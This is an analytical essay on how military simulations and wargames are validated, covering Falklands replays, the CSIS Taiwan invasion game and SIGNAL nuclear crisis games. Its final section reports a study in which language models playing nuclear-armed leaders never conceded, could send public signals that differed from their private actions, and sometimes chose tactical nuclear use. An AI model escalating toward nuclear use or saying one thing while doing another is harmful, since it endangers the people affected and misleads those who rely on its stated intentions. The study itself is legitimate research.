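Moffat also says that the analysts scaled the effectiveness of each engagement to the values seen in the war. Total losses equal the number of engagements multiplied by the average loss in each. If Argentina makes 100 attacks and each has a 9 per cent chance of costing Britain a ship, Britain loses nine ships on average. Moffat argues that because the analysts had fixed the average loss from history, the comparison was a fair test of the number of engagements, and so of how well the model represents commanders deciding when to fight.

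This argument is weak because the model's number of engagements was tuned to match history. Herington's team adjusted the aircraft turnaround times to produce the right number of sorties, and Argentine aircraft caused all nine British losses. Both numbers had therefore been adjusted towards the historical result, so it is not very impressive that their product came out near nine.

The timing of the simulated Argentine sorties is better evidence for the model than their total. Sorties rose sharply when the British ships moved into San Carlos, because simulated sensors found the ships and simulated commanders responded. Adjusting the model to match the total for the whole campaign would not by itself produce that rise.

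Dstl's second Falklands comparison shows even more clearly how much an analyst can change the result by choosing different inputs. COMAND left out the land battle, so the analysts used another simulation, SIMBAT, for the fight at Goose Green on 28 and 29 May, in which 18 British and 55 Argentine soldiers died. They defined strong, medium and weak forces, partly from interviews with veterans of the campaign, and ran all nine pairings 30 times each. A medium British force against a weak Argentine one gave 12 British and 52 Argentine casualties, close to the real figures. Two medium forces gave 79 British and 16 Argentine casualties. Across the nine pairings, the ratio of Argentine to British casualties ranged from 0.08 to 7.9, a factor of about a hundred.

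Moffat says the best match was the one he would have expected. He may well be right, since the Argentines were conscripts with barely four months' training, but the rating was made after the battle. An analyst rating the two forces in early May 1982 might have called both medium and forecast a British disaster. SIMBAT did better on the pace of the battle. In the best-matching pairing, the British took their first objective an hour early and reached their final positions about two hours late, in a battle that lasted most of a day. Earlier simulations had run such battles much too fast.

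The US Army had already tried replaying the Falklands war in a computer-assisted wargame with human players. *Falklands Wargame* (Hughes and Larson, 1986) reports the results of two games. Hughes and Larson set up the first with their normal procedures, compared it with history, then changed the inputs and played again.

| | History | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British combat ships lost | 7 of 25 | 9 of 9 | 4 of 13 |
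| British amphibious ships lost | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| British support ships lost | 2 of 36 | 9 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Argentine aircraft lost | 46 of 133 | 7 of 120 | 24 of 120 |
| British casualties at Goose Green | about 50 | 0 | 3 |

The first game is the better test because Hughes and Larson set its inputs before comparing its results with the real war. In that game, the British lost nearly their whole fleet, and then nobody was hurt in the battle at Goose Green. In the second game, ship losses were closer to the real ones, but there were still only 3 British casualties. Hughes and Larson stopped there because further changes could look like forcing the model to reproduce history. They deserve credit for stopping and for publishing the bad result. However, they decided afterwards that casualties had been the wrong thing to measure and used military judgement to call the results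 reasonable, so they were relying on face validation again.

Their "history" column also differs from Dstl's figures, listing 12 British ships lost where Dstl counted nine, and 46 Argentine aircraft where Dstl started from 70. The two teams probably set different boundaries for the campaign and defined "lost" differently. The number a model has to match therefore depends partly on who counted the losses, even for a recent, well-recorded war.

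Analysts usually guard against fitting by setting a model's inputs on one body of data and testing it on another. In a small example from Moffat's book, analysts fitted a model of human decisions to four rounds of a decision game and tested it on four others. Such a test matters most when the model will be used for something new. Gowlett (2013), in *Assessing the Military Impact of Capability Enhancement*, matched an Australian simulation to the air battles of 21 May 1982 and then gave the forces equipment they had not had. The historical match supports the study's starting point, but there are no data from 1982 to show whether the simulation handles the new equipment correctly.

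### Dupuy's case for many battles

Trevor Dupuy would have objected to relying on one war. He warned that a single historical example can mislead because its data may be wrong, or right but untypical. He recommended what he called an actuarial approach. An insurer can say a lot about ten thousand customers without knowing when any one of them will die, and Dupuy thought that large collections of battles showed similarly stable patterns. New weapons did not worry him much, since an analyst could compare their characteristics with those of old ones and adjust.

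His rule that a model should pick the right winner four times out of five is a stricter test when there are more battles. Coin tosses would get at least four out of five right 19 per cent of the time, but at least forty out of fifty less than once in 10,000 attempts. Even forty out of fifty is weak evidence if attackers usually win, because a model that always picked the attacker would score well without representing anything about combat.

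Dupuy's approach also has a weakness. He said that examples which break the pattern should be suspected of being "poor or false history". Some surely are, but an analyst who may discard battles that don't fit can protect any model, much as the NATO analysts in Dupuy's own story protected theirs by dismissing the example of 1940.

The Dupuy Institute has tested its combat model, the TNDM, on many battles. Its *Validating A Combat Model (Part VI)* (2019) gives the model's first prediction for each battle, then the result of a second run with a different combat effectiveness value, a multiplier for the quality of one side's troops. For an American attack at North Woods, the model first predicted a win for the defender, but it predicted the correct winner with a multiplier of 1.5 for the Americans. Getting the correct winner at Chaudun took a multiplier of 2.5, which the institute calls "outrageously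 high" and can't easily explain. For a South African attack at the Cuatir River, the institute reports that the model first predicted a draw. With a multiplier of 2.3, it predicted a South African win, with casualties and advance rates reasonably close to the record.

The first runs test prediction, and the model failed in these three battles. The second runs show that the model can reproduce the winner if someone supplies the right multiplier. That would be useful if analysts could work out the multiplier beforehand, for example from the same army's earlier battles. Otherwise, they can correct almost any wrong prediction by choosing a large enough multiplier.

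### The Ardennes data

In September 1987, a year after its Falklands replay, the US Army Concepts Analysis Agency ordered a much larger historical data set on the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, the German offensive also known as the Battle of the Bulge. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *The Ardennes Campaign Simulation Data Base (ACSDB)* describes how researchers compiled the data from archives in the United States, Britain and West Germany. Because the campaign was so large, analysts can compare a model with the records of many units over many days of fighting.

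Bauman (1997) used the data to check STOCEM, a simulation of war across a whole theatre, by comparing its front lines, equipment losses and casualties with the historical ones. His stated purpose was to improve the simulation's credibility, but the test could also have lowered it.

An analyst named Bracken fitted Lanchester's equations to the Ardennes campaign with some success. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) repeated the work with a more accurate fitting method, data from the entire campaign and the number of air sorties, and found that neither Lanchester's square law nor his law for area fire fitted. It then proposed a new form of the equations that did fit.

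That new form needs a test on a different campaign, since its author found it by looking at this one. The Dupuy Institute's similar data base for the 1943 battle of Kursk could provide that test. But according to the institute's *Validation Data Bases Available (Ardennes)* (2019), analysts have very rarely used such data for validation, and most of the profession gives the idea "lip service".

### Comparing two missile-defence simulations

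For some weapons, there is no war or exercise to compare a simulation with. Simpkins, Paulo and Whitaker (2001) faced this problem with ballistic missile defence in *Case Study in Modeling and Simulation Validation Methodology*. Few of the enemy missiles had ever been intercepted, and some had possibly never been launched outside tests. They therefore compared the new simulation, Wargame 2000, with the older Extended Air Defense Simulation (EADSIM), whose output they treated as "ground-truth".

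The comparison used three defensive batteries and six types of missile, with one battery facing one missile at a time. The measurements for each pairing were the time and range at which the radar detected the missile, and the times at which the first and last interceptors were launched and reached it. Excluding cases with no engagement or no data left 76 quantities to compare. EADSIM ran each scenario 100 times. Wargame 2000 runs in real time so that people can take part, and the budget covered only one run of each scenario.

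The statistical test asks whether that single run could have come from EADSIM. The team measured the gap between the Wargame 2000 time and EADSIM's average time, as a fraction of the average:

T = (EADSIM average − Wargame 2000 value) / EADSIM average

To find out how large a gap chance alone would produce, the team had a computer draw 100 of the EADSIM values at random, allowing repeats, and average them. The computer then drew one more value to stand in for Wargame 2000 and calculated the gap between that value and the average. The team repeated this a thousand times to see whether the real gap was unusually large.

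There were no significant differences on any measure for the third battery, and the results for the second were mixed. For the first, the differences were significant on nearly every measure, largely because EADSIM gave almost the same time in every run, so even a tiny gap counted as significant. Wargame 2000 also engaged two missiles that EADSIM never engaged, and failed to detect one that EADSIM detected.

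Simpkins and colleagues state that finding no difference does not show that the models are the same. From a single run, they could not tell whether Wargame 2000's results varied as much as EADSIM's or just happened to fall near the middle of EADSIM's range.

A hundred runs of each would have fixed that problem but would not have shown that either model was right about missiles. The team loaded both simulations with identical figures for the missiles, the interceptors and the positions of the batteries. If those figures made an enemy missile 20 per cent too easy to see on radar, both models would detect it too early and still agree. Wargame 2000 was also meant to match EADSIM, so a close match might show only that its programmers had reproduced EADSIM accurately. The comparison also left out whether the interceptor destroys its target, which is what a commander would most want to know.

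The "ground truth" also contained mistakes. In an early batch of EADSIM output, the team noticed runs in which an interceptor reached its target at the instant it was launched. That error was easy to see on a graph, but they warn that subtler ones could enter the baseline unnoticed. A new model that matched such a baseline would have reproduced them.

Comparing models is still useful because when two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and the disagreement shows analysts where to look. Here, much of the disagreement pointed to how Wargame 2000 handled radar detection. The next step would be to track a real missile with a real radar, which is expensive but possible. Analysts studying a possible war between China and the United States over Taiwan can test radars and missiles the same way, but they have no past war between those forces to replay.

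## Games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan

Taiwan is a democracy of 23 million people about 160 kilometres off the coast of China, which claims the island. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, built a wargame to examine whether a Chinese invasion in 2026 would succeed. They could estimate American missile stocks from budget documents and measure airfields on Google Earth, but they had no such sources for whether Taiwan would resist or whether the United States and Japan would fight.

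Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) report in *The First Battle of the Next War* that they played the game 24 times. They did so in 2022, according to Naval News' *CSIS Wargame*. Heath (2023) says 22 times in *Wargames Can’t Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, a Lawfare article. He may have had an earlier count, since his article appeared on 5 January, four days before the event announced in CSIS's *Report Launch―The First Battle of the Next War* (2023).

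### How a play works

One play of the game takes a day and usually covers about three weeks of war, in six turns of three and a half days each. Players move squadrons of 24 fighters or 12 bombers, groups of warships, and groups of four submarines across a map of the Western Pacific. They fight the ground battle on a second, more detailed map of Taiwan. The players act as military commanders and do not decide whether their country goes to war.

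Every game opens with a Chinese bombardment that destroys most of Taiwan's navy and air force. The designers worked out its effects in advance to save time. Each turn then begins with missiles launched from the ground, mostly at air bases and ships. Players give their aircraft, ships and submarines orders that last the whole turn, so they can't respond to events until the next one. China also ships troops across the strait. The designers measure its shipping capacity in tons per turn, and supplying the troops already ashore uses up a growing share of it.

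Rules and dice determined outcomes during play, and umpires used their own judgement only when players did something the rules did not cover. If the result was still unclear when the outside players finished, the staff sometimes played a few more turns. They then used their judgement to score the play as a Chinese victory, a Chinese defeat or some kind of stalemate.

### Where the numbers come from

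The designers used two methods to write the rules. One takes rates from past military operations. For example, they assumed that China would unload its ships about as fast as American forces did at Normandy and Okinawa. The other calculates the result of a whole attack from the probability that a single weapon destroys its target. This method suits missiles because nobody has yet fought a war in which both sides had large numbers of modern missiles.

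The rule for supersonic anti-ship missiles shows how the second method works. Suppose China fires 100 of them at a group of American warships:

1. Fifteen fail to launch or malfunction, leaving 85.
2. The ships fire two interceptors at each missile. Each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, so the chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. About eight missiles get through.
3. Guidance failures remove a tenth of those, leaving about seven.
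4. Jamming and close-range defences stop 70 per cent of the rest, and about two missiles hit a ship.

The designers also gave each side a 5 per cent chance of making a catastrophic mistake, such as a crew not reacting in time. With the defenders' mistakes included, they estimated an average of 7.4 hits per 100 missiles.

Cancian and colleagues turned this into a table for a 20-sided die, rolled once for every 25 missiles. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 one hit, 14 to 17 two, and 18 or 19 three. A 20 destroys the whole group of ships. (The printed table gives two hits a probability of 15 per cent, but four faces out of twenty make 20 per cent.) In their example, 24 Chinese bombers fire 96 missiles at two destroyers and a cruiser. The rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2, so each ship takes one hit and all three are out of action.

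Three of the four steps draw on combat records. In the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, 282 of 307 attempted Tomahawk missile launches achieved flight. The fourth step gives an interceptor a 70 per cent chance of success, which the designers themselves found optimistic. That figure rests on other analysts' estimates and on flight tests, including a series in which 79 of 97 attempts succeeded. But those tests were against ballistic missiles, which are different targets from sea-skimming cruise missiles.

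The interceptor figure strongly affects the result. If each interceptor had a 30 per cent chance of hitting, 49 per cent of missiles would get past both instead of 9 per cent. Hit rates have fallen that far between tests and combat before. One version of the Sidewinder air-to-air missile had a hit rate of 92 per cent in classified US Air Force tests and 13 per cent in Vietnam.

A 2020 study by B. R. Prakash, which Cancian and colleagues cite, counted the cruise missiles fired at warships since 1967. Of the 124 fired at ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 hit, or 27 per cent. That is nearly four times the rate in the game, although those attacks involved older ships and missiles. The designers therefore tried a variant in which a quarter of all anti-ship missiles hit. This applied to both sides but hurt China more, because China had far more ships exposed. If the game's standard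 hit rate is too low, the game understates American ship losses, but the finding that the invasion fails becomes stronger.

### What happened in the 24 plays

In the base scenario, the designers gave every assumption its most likely value. They played it three times. China lost two of these plays within ten days. In the other, its troops landed in the south and captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept the port closed. The designers scored that play as a stalemate going against China, whose position had become untenable by day 21. China lost at least 90 per cent of its amphibious fleet in all three plays.

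The defenders also lost heavily. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost* (2023) reports losses of 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese troops in the base scenario. Across the plays, the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships. Heath puts American aircraft losses at 200. Chinese missiles hit about 90 per cent of the lost aircraft on the ground at their bases.

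Those totals cover only the first three or four weeks. Cancian and colleagues expect a full campaign to take months and the heaviest ground fighting to come after the game stops. They also left out losses from fighting they assumed would occur in the South China Sea.

In the other 21 plays the designers changed one or more assumptions. The Chinese amphibious fleet lasted a week at most in the variants that favoured the defenders, and could last a month in those that favoured China. Taiwan stayed autonomous in most scenarios. The Debrief's *A Chinese Invasion of Taiwan Becomes Less Likely After Recent War Games* reports that China won clearly only when Taiwan fought alone. CSIS's designers mention two plays that continued to total conquest, so either they played the Taiwan-alone scenario more than once or The Debrief is wrong.

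China won none of the three plays of the base scenario, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for its chance of winning, even within the game, runs from 0 to 71 per cent. The destruction of the fleet is more informative than the number of wins because it happened every time and an analyst can examine the cause: the transports had to wait off the beaches, within range of missiles and submarines, while they unloaded.

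A single play could have been very misleading. In one play, the Chinese player tried to defend the mainland coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in the first turn. Later plays showed that the loss resulted from an unusually bad plan.

### Which assumptions mattered most

The designers identified 25 uncertain assumptions. Even if each could take only two values, there would be 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, combinations. With 24 plays, the designers usually had to change several assumptions at once, as Cady did with his tank data, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. The players also differed. One group fired its missiles as fast as possible while another saved them, and a careless analyst might have attributed the difference to whatever assumption had changed between the two plays.

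Cancian and colleagues accept that their design can't prove what caused what. Their judgement, after watching all the plays, is that the invasion probably fails if four conditions hold:

- Taiwan resists vigorously.
- The United States joins the war within days and with all its forces.
- American aircraft can use their bases in Japan.
- The United States has enough long-range anti-ship missiles that aircraft can carry.

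Only the last of these is about equipment, and it depends heavily on whether the JASSM-ER, a missile designed to hit targets on land, can also hit moving ships. The designers expected the United States to have about 450 specialised long-range anti-ship missiles in 2026, and about 3,650 of the related JASSM-ER. If the JASSM-ER can hit moving ships, the United States has about nine times as many missiles to fire at the invasion fleet. Public documents did not settle the question. The base scenario gives the JASSM-ER some ability against ships, and one variant gives it none.

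The designers made some assumptions that favoured China, including that its forces would unload ships as efficiently as the Americans did late in the Second World War, after years of practice that China has not had. One variant cut China's capacity by 30 per cent, to match the slower British unloading in the Falklands. The favourable assumption supports an a fortiori argument that if the invasion fails even when China lands its troops this well, it should be more certain to fail when China lands them badly.

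The argument doesn't extend to the game as a whole, because other assumptions in the base scenario favour the defenders. Taiwan resists as hard as it can, and the United States enters the war at once and can draw on its missile stocks in Europe and the Middle East. An analyst would need to make all the important assumptions favourable to China before claiming that a real invasion would go even worse for China.

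Leaked results from the Pentagon's classified games are gloomier. David Ochmanek, an analyst at RAND, said that in games against Russia and China the United States "gets its ass handed to it". The two sets of results may not conflict, since Pentagon games are often set as much as 20 years in the future and often test unusually hard cases. But the Pentagon games' assumptions are secret, so outsiders cannot change one and see whether the result changes. They can at least argue about the CSIS game's assumptions, which are published.

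### Which inputs can be checked

The inputs differ greatly in how much evidence anyone could collect about them before a war.

| Input | Base scenario | Evidence available before a war |
|---|---|---|
| **Can be checked** | | |
| American missile stocks | About 450 specialised anti-ship missiles and 3,650 JASSM-ERs | Budget and production records |
| Chinese missile stocks | Best public estimate; variants change parts of it by +50% or −25% | Intelligence, with large uncertainty |
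| Chance that an interceptor hits | 70% | Live-fire tests and combat records |
| JASSM-ER against moving ships | Some ability | Test shots at a moving target |
| Chinese sealift | Military ships plus civilian ferries | Ship counts and past landings |
| **Can be partly checked** | | |
| Chinese skill at landing troops | Equal to American forces late in the Second World War | Exercises, but no recent combat |
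| Quality of Taiwan's army | Active units equal to Chinese ones, reserves half as strong | Staffing and training records |
| Quality of Chinese pilots | Equal to American pilots in aircraft of the same generation | Training records and exercises |
| **Cannot be checked** | | |
| Taiwan's will to resist | Strong | Official statements and defence spending |
| American entry into the war | Immediate | Laws, statements and past decisions |
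| Japan's decisions | Allows use of bases; fights if attacked | Treaty, laws and past decisions |
| Use of nuclear weapons | None | Doctrine and statements |

Some of the game's conclusions depend mostly on its inputs. Aircraft losses on the ground, for example, depend on how many missiles China has, how much area each one covers and how much space there is to park aircraft. Cancian and colleagues say that calculations like this come from their modelling and not from anything the players did. They estimate that 400 more concrete aircraft shelters in Japan would cost about $2.4 billion. A sceptic can check the calculation behind that proposal without taking a view on Chinese politics.

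Assumptions about troop competence can matter more than accurate weapons data. Before the 1991 Gulf War, classified models with accurate weapons data predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties. According to Cancian and colleagues, the models were wrong because they assumed Iraqi troops were as competent as Soviet ones. Outside analysts had poorer weapons data but predicted fewer casualties, because they looked at how Arab armies had fought Israel in 1967.

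Taiwan's army raises the same difficulty. In 2020 it had filled only 81 per cent of its positions, and many combat units had between 60 and 80 per cent of their troops. These shortages are known, but nobody can measure how the remaining soldiers would fight for their homes. The designers tried a variant that cut the strength of Taiwanese units by a quarter. As in Cady's experiment, this shows how much the assumption affects the results but can't establish which version is right.

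The available evidence for the political inputs is what people say in peacetime. Cancian and colleagues quote Stacie Pettyjohn and Jennifer Kavanagh, who studied when countries let American forces use their territory and concluded that decisions in peacetime and in a crisis follow "fundamentally different dynamics". The designers varied the political inputs widely. The United States stays out in one variant and waits two weeks in another, and Japan fights from the first day in one variant and stays neutral in another. They left out a variant in which Taiwan surrenders at once, because there would be no war to play.

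A made-up calculation shows how much these political inputs limit a forecast. Suppose the military part of the game is perfect, and an invasion always fails if Taiwan resists, the United States fights promptly and Japan opens its bases. An analyst gives each of these conditions an 80 per cent chance. If they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. But Japan would be unlikely to take part without the United States, so the conditions are not independent. Depending on how closely they are linked, the chance of all three could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent, and more missile tests would not narrow that range.

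### Whether a game about war can say anything about deterrence

Heath, a defence researcher at RAND, argues that games like this one are useful for military questions but misleading about how to prevent a war. An admiral deciding where to send submarines mostly needs facts about military forces. A leader deciding whether to start a war also has to consider the economy, domestic politics, allies and what might follow. A game about that decision would have to weight each of these factors realistically.

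According to Heath, designers usually build scenarios by adding a crisis to the world as it is. But the reasons China and the United States are not at war, which may include trade and nuclear weapons, remain after the crisis begins, so we can learn little from the players' political choices about leaders who really are close to war. Heath would rather base scenarios on past wars between great powers, which tended to follow years of hostility, draw in many countries and last longer than military experts expected.

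One of his examples is unfair to CSIS. He groups its game with those that assume Japan would do little because of its legal limits, but the base scenario lets American forces fight from Japan from the start, and Japanese forces go on the offensive once China attacks Japanese territory or the American bases there.

Heath's proposed remedy also has a problem, because past wars show only what happened when deterrence failed. To find out what makes deterrence work, a designer would also need to study similar crises that ended peacefully. Heath expects even the best scenarios to give only a crude picture of a leader's incentives.

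His main objection still stands, and the CSIS designers accept much of it. They assume that China has already decided to invade and don't claim to explain why. Even so, they urge the United States to strengthen deterrence immediately, and Heginbotham (2023) writes in *Why We Believe the U.S. Still Has the Upper Hand in War* that China would lose if the United States keeps investing in deterrence and intervenes vigorously.

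The best defence of this is that a government has less reason to order an invasion it expects to fail. Evidence about who would win therefore matters for deterrence, even if it comes from a game with no Chinese leader in it. This is a good argument, but it requires Chinese leaders to reach the same conclusion as CSIS. Cancian and colleagues say that China might invade because of domestic politics or faulty intelligence. They also warn that China might see how heavy American losses would be even in victory and decide that the United States would not accept them.

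China could also choose something other than an invasion. The designers mention a blockade, which might appeal more to a cautious government. Better defences against a landing could deter an invasion but make a blockade more attractive. CSIS later ran separate games on a blockade and on nuclear use.

The difficulty is clearest in the designers' advice about moving forces during a crisis. In the base scenario, the United States tries to deter China before the war by sending an extra carrier group towards Japan and bombers to Guam, which puts them within range of a surprise missile attack. One variant keeps them out of range, and the designers recommend against deployments that create such easy targets. The game can show how many ships and aircraft the United States would save by holding them back, but in every play China has already decided to attack, so it can't show whether sending them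 would have prevented the war.

The games leave out nuclear weapons for a similar reason. In some variants, American forces cannot strike mainland China because the president fears nuclear escalation. The designers set that rule before play begins, and neither side can use nuclear weapons.

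## Nuclear crisis games with human and AI players

The CSIS invasion games left out nuclear weapons, but other researchers have built games about the decision to use them. A team from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, ran one called SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands) hundreds of times with human players. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had AI language models play the leaders in a different nuclear crisis game.

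### The complexity–scarcity gap

Nuclear crises are too complex for analysts to model from first principles and too rare to have supplied much data. SIGNAL is meant to deal with this problem, which Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*.

The usual way to model a crisis from first principles is game theory. The analyst assumes what each side wants and knows, then calculates the best strategies. Most models of nuclear deterrence have two players who each choose once, because the calculations quickly become unmanageable with more players or choices. Even a "truel", a duel between three people, can have a surprising answer. Suppose the three fire in turn, from the worst shot to the best, and their chances of hitting are one in three, two in three and certain. The worst shot survives about 31 per cent of the time by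 aiming at the best shot, but about 40 per cent by missing on purpose and letting the other two shoot at each other. A real crisis is more complicated than a truel because it also has allies, bluffs and several kinds of weapon.

*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) mentions a data set of 482 international crises between 1918 and 2016, but there is little data of any kind on nuclear crises, and no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war. Analysts therefore end up with models that are too simple or mostly reflect their own assumptions.

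Lakkaraju and colleagues propose to produce the missing data by having many people play the same game, SIGNAL. They hope that other researchers will use the results to build, calibrate and validate models of conflict. But the results are not enough to validate a model, because SIGNAL is itself a model, like the simulation that Wargame 2000 was checked against.

### How SIGNAL works

Three people play Green, Purple and Orange, imaginary countries on a map of hexagons. The designers avoided real countries so that players would not act out what they thought Russia or China would do. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, while Orange has only conventional forces but slightly better access to resources. Players score points for building towns and bases, gathering resources and losing as little territory as possible. The player with the best relative score after five rounds wins, and can do so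 without fighting.

Each round has three phases:

1. In the signalling phase, all players place tokens on hexagons where they might act and put action cards face down. The back of a card shows whether it is for building, conventional force or a nuclear weapon, but not which weapon or where it might go. Each card costs a token, so threats have a price, but players can bluff.
2. In the action phase, players take turns in random order and decide which of those cards to use.
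3. In the upkeep phase, they collect income, pay for their population and count the score.

Players can also talk and trade. Some asked their rivals to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and some made alliances and then broke them. Fixed rules determine what every card does, so the game has no umpire.

The designers wanted to know how "tailored" nuclear weapons affect the chance of nuclear use. These include low-yield weapons and weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Some strategists think these weapons strengthen deterrence because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat to use them. Others think they make nuclear war more likely for the same reason. In SIGNAL, a high-yield weapon permanently destroys six hexagons and a low-yield weapon destroys one.

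In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) report on 425 online games. Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons in 209 games and also had tailored weapons in the other 216. The players came from a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), a social science laboratory at Berkeley, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Reddie and Goldblum excluded games that lasted fewer than three full rounds or that a player abandoned.

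### How often players used nuclear weapons

Reddie and Goldblum analysed the games with logistic regression, which estimates how a condition changes the odds of an event. Their equation for the probability p that somebody uses a nuclear weapon is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.981 + 0.021x

Here x is 1 if the players have tailored weapons and 0 if they don't. When x is 0, the odds are e^0.981, or about 2.67 to 1, a probability of 73 per cent. Reddie and Goldblum publish the coefficients but not the raw counts, which can be calculated from them. The table also covers a survey in which they gave 208 people similar choices.

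| | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Games** | | |
| Any nuclear use | 152 of 209 (73%) | 158 of 216 (73%) |
| Nuclear use before the final round | 127 of 209 (61%) | 142 of 216 (66%) |
| High-yield use | 149 of 209 (71%) | 149 of 216 (69%) |
| **Survey** | | |
| Recommended nuclear use | 34 of 104 (33%) | 67 of 104 (64%) |
| Ranked nuclear use first | 9 of 104 (9%) | 16 of 104 (15%) |

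(High-yield weapons were the only kind in the first set of games, so 152 and 149 ought to be the same number. The researchers may have miscoded a few games.)

Tailored weapons made no statistically significant difference to nuclear use in the games, but this does not show that they had no effect. If the true rate without them is 73 per cent, the data are compatible with tailored weapons lowering it to about 64 per cent or raising it to about 81 per cent, so the result does not settle the debate over their effect.

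Reddie and Goldblum also say that players treated low-yield weapons as a substitute for high-yield ones. The games give little support for this, since a drop from 71 to 69 per cent could easily be chance. Their separate analysis of nuclear use by individual players adds no evidence. It has the same coefficients as the analysis by game, apparently because it counts each game's outcome twice, once for each nuclear-armed player.

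The end of the game clearly affected players' decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 41 of the 425 games, the only nuclear use came in the final round, when no rival could retaliate. Leaders in a real crisis don't know which turn is the last. Reddie and Goldblum expected this final-round effect and ran their analysis with and without that round.

The survey produced a different result. Respondents advised a leader on how to respond to a rival's plan for a military base near their country, then to an anonymous cyberattack, and finally to a nuclear threat. Having tailored weapons nearly doubled the share who recommended nuclear use. But respondents could recommend as many options as they liked, and when Reddie and Goldblum counted only those who ranked nuclear use first, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

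Reddie and Goldblum say they would ideally have validated the game against real events, but used the survey because there were so few. The comparison shows that the method affects the answer, but it can't show which method is closer to how leaders behave. In *Play to prevent*, a European Leadership Network commentary, Rautenbach (2025) argues that games are more realistic than surveys because players are immersed in a contest where their choices have consequences. This is plausible, but the only consequence in SIGNAL is a lower score.

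### What repetition and random assignment establish

SIGNAL changes one condition and holds the rest fixed, which the CSIS designers could seldom do with only 24 plays. Random assignment spreads cautious and reckless players roughly evenly between the two conditions. If the difference in results is too large to be due to chance, the weapons caused it. More games make smaller effects detectable.

Lakkaraju and colleagues say they aim to detect such a change, not to predict behaviour. They add that a comparison within the game can be sound even if players don't act as they would in real life. That is correct, but a government deciding whether to build low-yield weapons needs to know whether the change would also occur outside the game.

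There is a particular reason to doubt that SIGNAL players' choices predict those of real leaders. Players used nuclear weapons in 73 per cent of games, while no state has used one in war since 1945. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear use happens in scenarios but not in practice, and considers what would change if scenarios included the political difficulty of using these weapons. A SIGNAL player has no voters, no cabinet and no children living in the target area. If those are what restrain a president, a smaller bomb might tempt the player but not the president. Smaller bombs might instead make less difference to the player than to the president, because a player who already uses large weapons freely has little need of small ones.

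SIGNAL provides some evidence on whether players' expertise affects results. Games with more players who had worked in national security did not have significantly more or less nuclear use overall, but each additional player with that background raised the odds of high-yield use by about 40 per cent. Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to use nuclear weapons first, although this result was weaker. With so many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. Working in national security is also very different from being responsible for a decision that could kill millions of people.

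### The exchange in *Science*

SIGNAL's designers had argued about this with other wargamers before they published their main results. In December 2018, *Next-generation wargames*, an article in *Science* by Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, made the case for running wargames as experiments. Jenny Oberholtzer and four colleagues replied in *Science* in March 2019. Reddie and Goldblum later cited that reply as an example of doubts about using players who are not senior policymakers to study security questions. The designers answered that researchers should test whether experts play differently instead of assuming it. This is a good answer for experts, whom researchers can recruit. It is less helpful for heads of government, who rarely have a day free for a wargame and whose choices would still be made in a game rather than a real crisis.

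The disagreement is also about umpires. In a traditional seminar game, officials describe in their own words what they would do, and umpires decide what happens next. A player can propose a secret envoy, a fake accident or anything else the designers never considered. In SIGNAL, players can invent agreements with each other, but they can only carry out actions printed on the cards. Letchford and colleagues present SIGNAL as a complement to seminar games and accept that it lacks their contact with professional policymakers. They object to umpires because nobody can repeat an umpire's judgement exactly and umpires introduce their own biases.

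Each side is right about a different use of wargames. One inventive player and a sensible umpire may be more useful than 400 identical games for finding an option that nobody had considered. Rautenbach says that Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, helped move US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. But it was only one play, and although its effect on policy shows it was persuasive, that doesn't make its results valid.

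SIGNAL has no umpire, so its designers made decisions that an umpire would otherwise make. For example, they decided in advance that a high-yield weapon destroys six hexagons. If they had chosen twenty, players might have been more reluctant or more eager to use it. An umpire makes such decisions during the game, when players can at least dispute them.

### Payne's games between language models

In the preprint *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The results may not hold for later versions of these models.

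The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each turn, both sides chose without seeing the other's choice for that turn. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions came from a list of 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted the list from the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist. He gave each option a number for his own analysis, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

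The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When they backed off, they only reduced the violence. After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 passed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its appearances in open-ended games, but in every appearance in games with a deadline. As in SIGNAL, the end of the game seems to have affected play. However, Payne did not assign deadlines at random. They came with particular scenarios, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

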